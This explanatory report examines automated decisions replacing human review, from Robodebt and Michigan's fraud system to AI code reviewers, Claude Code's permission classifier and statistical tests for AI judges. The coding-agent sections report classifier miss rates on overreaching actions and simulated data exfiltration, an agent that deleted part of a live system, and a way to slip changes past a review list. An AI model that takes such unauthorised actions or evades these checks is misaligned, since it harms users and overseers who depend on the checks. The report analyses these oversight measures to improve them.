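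The Minister for Social Services nevertheless proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, according to a library summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. Ministers therefore approved the savings without seeing the main legal objection to the department's method of obtaining them.

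The commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed introduction and later "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. The department removed officers' checks without a validated error rate, although it could have tested averaging against payslips it already held.

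Criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years, according to the regulator APRA's summary of the findings, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals during that time. Those first-level decisions were not public and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could keep using averaging on other people after repeated losses. By not appealing, the department also avoided a higher-level ruling that might have bound it.

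The scheme also continued after a law firm's draft opinion in 2018 said that averaging was unlawful. The Department of Social Services never had the draft completed. The government's Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019. In November, the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

By then the government had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS. It promised refunds in 2020, and a class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission led claimants to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

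### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A government could therefore automate benefit debts if its parliament passed a law with adequate safeguards, but Robodebt had no such law.

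The United Kingdom replaced its version of this rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make most such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

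*Meaningful human involvement* explains how the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, applies the test. The person must have the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision before it takes effect, and must consider whether it is right. In one example, a recruiting manager can see every applicant's answers but only glances at those the software has marked red before rejecting the applicants. Those rejections count as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Helping to design the software does not count as involvement either.

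Michigan's records show why the test has to look at each decision, because a record of a person handling a file does not establish that the person made the decision. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but its final review put 64% of the cases it examined in that category. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in answers he had given on paper two years earlier and opened the files. MiDAS closed them about four hours later with findings of fraud. One employee testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

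By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

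Even then, the Act will not generally require a person to check each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. The Act may not cover systems like MiDAS and Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR covers automated decisions based on personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI.

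### Review on request or review of every case

Most of these European and British safeguards give people a right to human review on request. That can work if they know about the decision, can see what is wrong with it and lose nothing while they wait. A customer refused a refund meets the first two conditions. Many people in Michigan did not know that the state had accused them, and many in Australia could not check a calculation about work they had done years earlier. If staff review every case, the person wronged does not have to request it, but the reviewer still needs better evidence than the software had.

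Governments that want looser rules argue that compulsory review delays decisions and can lead reviewers to simply approve what the software proposes. British ministers said the old Article 22 was unclear and discouraged useful automation. The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. It also wants to amend the GDPR so that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

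These arguments are strong for decisions in a person's favour, such as approving a complete application for benefits the same day, but much weaker for accusations and debts. Michigan made about 67,700 fraud findings in 22 months. The agency, which had cut more than 400 staff, would have needed about 11 full-time staff to check every finding at half an hour each, or about 85 at four hours each.

A government could therefore automate approvals and keep human review for decisions that take money away. US rules for unemployment insurance already require something close to this. Kohl cites Department of Labor guidance from 2023 that bars states from deciding cases from automated fraud flags without human review.

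## Software changes and agent actions approved without a person

Some software companies now let a machine approve code changes that look harmless and have a person review the rest. Suppose a programmer at the refund shop wants to extend the return period from 30 to 60 days. She edits a copy of the code and submits her changes in what programmers call a pull request. Automated tests run the new version on sample orders and compare the results with the expected ones. In a step called code review, a colleague reads the changed lines and either approves them or asks for corrections. After approval, she merges the changes into the main copy of the code, which the shop uses to update its live website.

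GitHub, a service on which programmers store and review code, advises reviewers to follow the most critical path from input to output, check boundary values such as zero and the maximum, and require a new test that the old code fails. For the refund change, a reviewer might check an order that a customer returns on exactly the 60th day.

Reviewing code takes time, and AI tools have increased the amount of code to review. At the business software company Salesforce, code volume rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the time people spent reviewing the largest requests levelled off or fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them properly. Planting faults to see whether reviewers caught them would have been a better test, but people seem unlikely to review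 longer changes as well as before without spending more time.

### Mirage's list of high-risk files

The software company Mirage used to require an engineer's approval for every pull request. Its output of code changes, adjusted for headcount, rose by 146% in a year, and changes waited for reviewers. *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes the policy Mirage adopted in response, which lets most changes merge without a person's approval. The 146% growth was a reason for the policy, so it isn't evidence that the policy worked.

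A script sets the risk class based on which files a change modifies. If even one file is in a location listed as sensitive, the whole change is high-risk. The script repeats the check whenever the author alters the request.

| What the change touches | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity, encryption, database structure, server setup, outside code packages | A person other than the author must approve | No further review required |
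| The script and list that set the risk class | A person other than the author must approve | No further review required |
| Anything else | An AI reviewer or a person must approve | A person reviews every change that the AI approved, once a week |

The classification rule must itself be on the list of code that can't be changed without a person's approval. Otherwise a programmer could remove the login service from the list in one change approved only by the AI, then alter the login service in a second change that no person has to review.

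The AI reviewer, Anthropic's model Claude Opus, comments on the change and recommends approving or correcting it. The system treats anything short of a clear approval, such as "Conditionally Approve", as a request for corrections.

Sorting changes by file location is more objective than using Meta's questionnaire, but it is a crude measure of risk. The refund shop might keep its return period in an ordinary settings file that nobody thought to list as needing review. Typing 600 days instead of 60 would then be classed as low-risk, while correcting a spelling mistake in the login service would require a person's approval. Zakariasson (2026) objects in *Agentic codeowners* that such rules require the same review for a safe reorganisation of 50 files as for a three-line change to a critical file.

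Mirage's weekly review is meant to catch these gaps. A person reads every AI-approved change, not just a sample. But because changes no longer wait for a reviewer before going live, a wrong return period could be live for a week before anyone looks at it.

Mirage agreed the policy with its auditors, Richey May, because its customers' trust depends partly on SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies control their systems. The relevant criterion requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes but, like the FTC's order to Meta, does not specify that a person must give the approval. Mirage believes a company can meet the criterion with controls that stop any one person from releasing a risky change alone.

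### Letting a model judge the risk

Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, uses a language model to rate the risk of each code change. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the results in a codebase that includes the company's sign-up pages and customer dashboards. The codebase receives over 400 pull requests a week, more than 230 of which now merge without a human reviewer. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

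A model can assess what a change does as well as where it is, so it might detect the 600-day return period. It can also underrate the risk of a dangerous change, so Vercel applies two fixed rules regardless of the model's rating. Changes to 100 or more files are always high-risk, and changes to certain protected locations always require human review. Engineers can report wrong ratings, and Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to its tests of the model. But engineers have more reason to report a harmless change that was held up than a risky one that went straight through, so these reports probably undercount the more serious errors.

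Merge times measure speed, not safety. To check safety, a company could compare the share of changes it had to reverse before and after it removed human review, or have people recheck a random sample of the changes approved without a person.

The rating model can change too. The software company Ona requires its head of product design and engineering to approve any change to its automated reviewer's evaluation logic, criteria or instructions. The reviewer approved its first software change on 13 March 2026. Stark says that replacing the AI model also counts as a material change to the policy. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, lets the company improve its software without restarting the doctors' checks.

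### Coding agents that ask a model for permission

Coding agents also run commands on a programmer's computer, and some of these can delete files or send data elsewhere before anyone reviews the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when the company introduced an automatic alternative, a few months before it measured the 97% mentioned earlier. Some users had stopped reviewing altogether. Anthropic says that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

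People paid more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that asking people about a few plans makes better use of their attention than asking about hundreds of commands.

In auto mode, the agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since the user can inspect and undo those edits. A classifier, itself a language model, checks all other actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. It then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged, and can allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision.

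Anthropic tested the classifier at launch on three sets of actions.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed errors on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed errors on artificial attempts to send out sensitive data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

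The second stage prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions, but the two stages together let through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the first stage alone. Developers of software that clears X-rays make the opposite choice and accept many false alarms to avoid misses. Anthropic's choice makes sense partly because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which leaves the user clicking through prompts again. With the first stage alone, harmless work would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 actions on average. With both stages, it would take about 5,000.

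The 17% figure is the most relevant but also the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history.

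At launch, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. It later compared the classifier with typical user behavior. In one test, paid testers stopped far fewer planted commands than the classifier did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

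Another test provides little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier blocks attacks. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the classifier to block.

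Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. Administrators at larger organisations initially decided whether to turn it on. Users can switch back. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Proofs in place of reviewers

Formal verification can prove that a program has certain properties, whereas a classifier only estimates whether an action is safe. Someone states a property, such as that the program never crashes, in precise mathematical language, and someone else (or an AI) writes a proof. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. An invalid proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

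Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs can use. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Even a long fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs.

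Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that the proofs apply within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs total about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read, but only the checker needs to process them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

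These proofs are much stronger evidence than a clean test record, but only about the property they cover. A program proved never to crash could still refuse every refund, or count the return period from the purchase date when it should use the delivery date. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Claude did prove something broader about the Linux version of zlib, a compression program, which is that it follows a published standard, but few companies have such an exact standard for their own software.

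Someone therefore has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one, and AI systems can get it wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9, or 45. The system translated the claim into formal language but made *x* a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the formal statement assumed something impossible, and in logic anything follows from an impossibility. A checker would correctly accept a proof of that statement, although the original claim was false. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements were technically valid and only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

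The mathematical model of the computer can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a 1.6-million-line proof, written with AI agents, that verifies 6,657 lines of code in the small operating system xv6. The researchers did not need to inspect the proof, but the result still depended on a meaningful theorem and an accurate model of the processor. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model.

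In some projects, agents write proofs about the code while people keep authority over the models and specifications. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes one such project, which covered parts of a compression library. Once people have approved a specification, a company can require a new proof against it every time the code changes, whereas most of the evidence that organisations use to remove reviewers may not apply to the next version of a system.

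### Amazon's outages and the return of sign-off

Amazon has restored some human review after failures, though it disputes part of what newspapers reported. In the first case, in December 2025, its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live system. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage, according to Tech Brew (2026). Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes a statement in which the company blamed "misconfigured access controls" and not AI. An engineer had been using broader permissions than expected.

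After the failure, Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which added a human check on access to live systems. But The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

The later evidence is less certain. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but that someone then deleted the reference. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's report that Amazon had begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

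Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such approval. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

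A separate report, based on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, according to NDTV. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI help. Restoring review for every change would also be sensible, since outdated advice from a colleague could have caused the same outage as outdated advice from an AI tool. A 90-day limit is easy to administer, but a fall in serious incidents would be a better reason to end the extra review.

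### Mistakes a company can undo

Amazon also said that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to affect more than it should have. Limiting how far a mistake can spread is an alternative to having someone check for it. At Rootly, a software company described by InfoQ (2026), engineers turn on a new feature for their own team first, then for a handful of customers, then 10%, then everyone. They regard this gradual release as the real review. They also judge a change's risk by how much damage it could do, not by its length.

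Whether a human check before release is worth its cost depends on the chance *p* that a change is harmful, the share *c* of harmful changes that a reviewer catches, and the loss *L* that catching one prevents. If a review costs *r*, including the delay, it pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose a review costs the refund shop $50, one change in 200 is harmful, and reviewers catch half of those. Review then pays only if a harmful change would cost more than $20,000. A broken checkout page that the shop can restore within an hour might cost $2,000, so a $50 review would save an average of $5. Releasing such changes to 10% of customers first would reduce the loss further. Permanently deleting the shop's order records might cost $500,000, so reviewing changes that could do this would cover its cost even if only one in 5,000 were harmful.

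A gradual release does not protect against a command that deletes the whole database at once, and reversing a change cannot retrieve customer data that someone has already copied. Auto mode accordingly lets agents edit project files freely but checks actions that are destructive or reach outside the project. Mirage likewise requires a person to approve changes to its database structure and encryption.

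Other mistakes are easy to correct in the code but have lasting effects. If the shop's website mistakenly offers returns for 600 days, an engineer can restore the right number in a minute, but the shop may have to honour the offer for everyone who bought something in the meantime. Gradual release might not expose the error, because the site would work normally and customers would have no reason to complain. A weekly review like Mirage's would limit the damage to about a week's orders. If that is too much, a person should check the change before release.

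## Statistical tests for replacing human graders with an AI judge

A company that lets a language model approve code changes needs a way to decide whether the model's judgments can replace a person's. Testing organisations faced this problem earlier, when software began to score school essays. Because essays have no answer key, these organisations compared the software's scores with those of trained human graders. Researchers have since developed formal tests for AI judges based on the same comparison.

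### Acceptance rules for essay-scoring software

The simplest comparison is exact agreement, the share of essays to which the software and a person give the same score. It treats a one-point gap like a three-point gap, and some of the agreement is luck. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects both faults:

κ = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between the two sets of scores) ÷ (the sum expected by chance)

The expected sum is the sum we would get if each grader kept their overall mix of scores but assigned the scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

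Suppose a teacher scores 100 short answers and gives 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. If software assigned the same mix of scores at random, it would on average differ from her by one point on 48 answers and by two points on 18. The expected sum of squared differences is therefore 48 + 18 × 4 = 120.

| Software | Exact agreement | Gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 of one point | 20 | 0.83 |
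| B | 80% | 20 of two points | 80 | 0.33 |
| C, which gives every answer a 1 | 40% | 60 of one point | 60 | 0 |

Software C scores zero because its expected sum is also 60. It agrees with the teacher on 40 answers without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

The best-known acceptance rules come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Texas, which cites them for its school tests, applies three:

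- Kappa between the software and the final human score should be at least 0.70.
- Kappa should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human graders.
- The software's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Texas uses the first rule for total essay scores, the second where it can compare two human graders directly, and the third for both. Under the second rule, the standard depends on how closely the human graders agree, so if two graders agree with a kappa of only 0.60, software can pass with a kappa of 0.50.

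The third rule is needed because software can agree closely with people and still make all its mistakes in one direction. If the software matched the teacher on 89 of the 100 answers and scored each of the other 11 one point lower, kappa would be about 0.91. The averages would differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, so the software would pass. At that rate, 400,000 students in a school year would lose a total of 44,000 points on one question.

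### Texas replaces most of its graders

Texas redesigned its state tests (STAAR) to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Human scoring would have cost an estimated $15–20 million a year, The Dallas Express reported. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, made the change itself. It set the rules for which answers people would score, and two contractors, Cambium and Pearson, did the scoring under its direction. The agency first tried the software on answers from spring 2023, which people had already scored in full. According to its notice, the agency announced the new system in September 2023 and used it for that December's essays. The main tests followed in spring 2024.

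Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), software scores every answer in English. People then rescore at least 25% of those answers, and their scores replace the software's. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives results for 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts.

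| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual wording or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| The software had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All reasons | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

This combines exception review with a random sample, so the agency can check for errors among answers the software scored confidently. The graders do not see the software's score, whereas the clinicians in Doctronic's urgent-care study had read the AI's note. The contractors retrained the software on answers from the current test and rescored everything, so the check covers the version that produced the final scores.

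All 24 questions met the agency's criteria on the random sample. However, the contractors had used part of that sample to retrain the software, which somewhat inflates the result. They held out about 15% of the retraining data for a cleaner test.

The random check also leaves out essays that receive an automatic zero. The software gives a zero, without human review, to any essay that has eight words or fewer or is at least 80% copied from the test. In third grade, these and similar rules applied to 15.7% of essays, from about 56,000 children. Most of those essays probably deserved a zero, and the agency had set the thresholds using earlier data, but the 2024 check could not show how many essays received a zero they did not deserve.

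Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, objected to the change in a letter to the education commissioner. An agency spokesperson replied that a committee had heard about the plan in August 2022. Another complaint was that the software scored more harshly than people and that fewer students would pass. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a document from a regional school support centre, responds by citing the trial on the 2023 answers. The rule on average scores is the relevant safeguard, and the 2024 results are evidence against a large overall difference. A smaller difference could still affect many children, as the example of the 11 lost points shows.

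A parent or school district can pay to have a person rescore an answer, and the agency waives the fee if the score changes. As with appeals in Michigan, this helps only those who suspect a mistake and ask for a review. The agency's 2024 report proposed ways to keep the share of answers scored by people at about 25% while having the first version refer fewer answers to them. Texas may have changed the shares since then.

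### The Alternative Annotator Test

Essay-scoring rules set a pass mark for agreement, but a mark that suits one task may be too high or too low for another. On a hard task, even a good human grader often disagrees with the majority. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model in turn with each of at least three human annotators (people who label or score items).

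Suppose *m* annotators and a model label the same *n* items. The test has five steps.

1. Leave out annotator *j*. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as *j*, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Let *M*ⱼ be the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as *j* did. Let *H*ⱼ be the share on which *j* matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both.
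3. Choose a margin, ε, to allow for the model's lower cost. Test whether *M*ⱼ is greater than *H*ⱼ − ε, using *t*ⱼ = (*d*ⱼ − ε) ÷ (*s*ⱼ ÷ √*n*). Here *d*ⱼ is *H*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ, and *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, which are +1 if the person matched better, −1 if the model did, and 0 for a tie.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. Then correct for having run several tests, since each gives the model another chance to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with (*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*). The model wins against every annotator up to the last one whose *p*-value is within its limit.
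5. Divide the number of wins by *m* to get the winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

This test is a form of non-inferiority test, since it allows the model to be slightly worse than the person it replaces. For scores on a scale, the first step can use how far apart the scores are instead of whether they match exactly.

Suppose three teachers, Ann, Ben and Cara, score 100 short answers from 0 to 2, and so does a model. On one answer, Ann, Cara and the model give a 2 and Ben gives a 1. When Ben is left out, the model matches both remaining teachers and Ben matches neither, so the model does better. When Ann is left out, she and the model each match Cara but not Ben, which is a tie. Over all 100 answers, with a margin of 0.15, the results are:

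| Left out | Model better | Tie | Teacher better | *M*ⱼ | *H*ⱼ | *t*ⱼ | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 82 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −3.05 | 0.0015 |
| Ben | 12 | 78 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −3.61 | 0.0002 |
| Cara | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −1.14 | 0.13 |

With three annotators, the limits for the sorted *p*-values are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Ben's and Ann's *p*-values are within their limits and Cara's is not, so the model wins two of the three comparisons and passes with a winning rate of 0.67. However, the data do not show that the model is an acceptable substitute for Cara, the most reliable of the three, so a school that used this result to replace all its graders would be replacing her without that evidence.

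Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models (two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3). All six are now old, so the results are more useful for showing how much the task matters than for judging current models. The models in the table received instructions but no worked examples. Two of them could not process images.

| Task | Annotators | Margin | Models that passed |
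|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on food, service and other aspects in those reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| How climate news frames its subject | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support offered to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
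| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 students | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Which of two chatbots answered better | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Two models passed the test on the summaries after seeing four scored examples, so the chatbot comparison was the only one that no model passed. Models usually needed fewer than 100 items to pass with a margin of 0.20, and typically 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.10.

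### What AltRA-Test changes

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Large projects often lack such data because a crowd worker may label only three items, or a published dataset may not record who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

Their method, published in November 2026, does not need to know who the annotators are. It compares panels made up only of people with panels in which the model has replaced one person:

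1. Draw items at random from the dataset until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three human labels at random. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of its labels with the model's.
3. Calculate the agreement within the human panels, *R*ₕ, and within the mixed panels, *R*ₘ. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators.
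4. Calculate (*R*ₘ − *R*ₕ) + ε, where the margin ε is 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin allows the model to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panels' agreement can fall to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues first tried AltRA-Test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the people. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed. With 200 items, 98% of them passed, as did about 1% of the less accurate models. At any given rate of wrongly passing less accurate models, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test did. On tasks with only two possible labels, which were harder, 82% of the better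 models passed with 200 items. Many approval decisions have only two possible outcomes, so an organisation testing a yes-or-no AI judge should plan for more than 100 items.

On the real datasets, 71 of 201 model-task combinations passed when the model had to reason before answering. The number rose to 95 when each model could use whichever prompting method worked best. The second figure is probably too high, because trying up to five methods on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck. An organisation should choose its prompt and then test it on new items.

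The claim that about 100 items often suffice is also based only on models that had passed with 300 items, for which the median number needed was 111. It therefore shows how soon a good result becomes clear, while the simulations are better evidence of how often a poor model would pass.

The two tests can also disagree. Omar and colleagues could apply both to 94 combinations, and the verdicts matched in 68. In a task about recognising irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. Without correct answers, nobody can tell which verdicts were right. An organisation that ran both tests and reported the more favourable result could therefore mislead its readers, so it should name its test in advance.

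### Where human agreement is the wrong standard

Both tests, like the essay-scoring rules, use agreement among people in place of the correct answer. This works well if people are usually right and make different mistakes. One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs, has known correct labels, and people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

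The tests are much less reliable when the human graders share a mistake. Suppose the scoring guide says to ignore spelling, but Ann, Ben and Cara all take off a point for it on 20 of 100 answers and score the other 80 correctly. One model makes the same mistake, and another follows the guide.

| | Correct scores | Compared with each teacher | Result with a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the mistake | 80 of 100 | Ties on all 100 answers | Passes |
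| Model that follows the guide | 100 of 100 | Worse on 20 answers, ties on 80 | Fails |

AltRA-Test would also fail the accurate model. The three teachers agree perfectly, so the test's margin is zero, and the accurate model would lower the agreement. The model that copies the mistake would leave agreement unchanged and narrowly fail, because the result must be above zero.

This example is extreme because every teacher makes the mistake every time. Omar and colleagues simulated people who tended to choose the same wrong answer on only some of the items they got wrong. The share of better models that passed fell to 91%. In the same simulation, 18% of the models that were less accurate than the people passed the Alternative Annotator Test, compared with 2% for AltRA-Test. The newer test is more robust, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.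 For example, Michigan's investigators and its software both treated averaged wages as proof of fraud.

Using more graders of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) examines a measure of how well software predicts the average score a student would get from many graders. Averaging removes the effect of one grader's bad day or severity, but leaves any mistake that all the graders make.

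A better reference standard can reveal mistakes that the model and human graders share. For IDx-DR, specialists graded more detailed photographs than the software received. One version of Calderon and colleagues' test compares both the model and ordinary annotators with one trusted expert. Another compares them with known answers and sets the margin to zero. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60, but the winning rate shows that it beats only one of the three people.

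An organisation can also make a test easier to pass by comparing the AI judge with weak human annotators. Calderon and colleagues warn about this and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. A pass can be meaningless when agreement is very low. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random passed AltRA-Test in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher.

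### Passing on average and failing on serious cases

A model can also pass by doing well only on common cases. In the summary dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark of 5 for factual consistency. A program that always answered 5 would tie or win on at least 89 of 100 typical summaries. Even if it lost on the other 11, it would easily pass with a margin of 0.20. But it would miss every summary that misstated its source, and finding those is the main reason to check. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight, which corrects this problem if the sample contains enough items with those labels.

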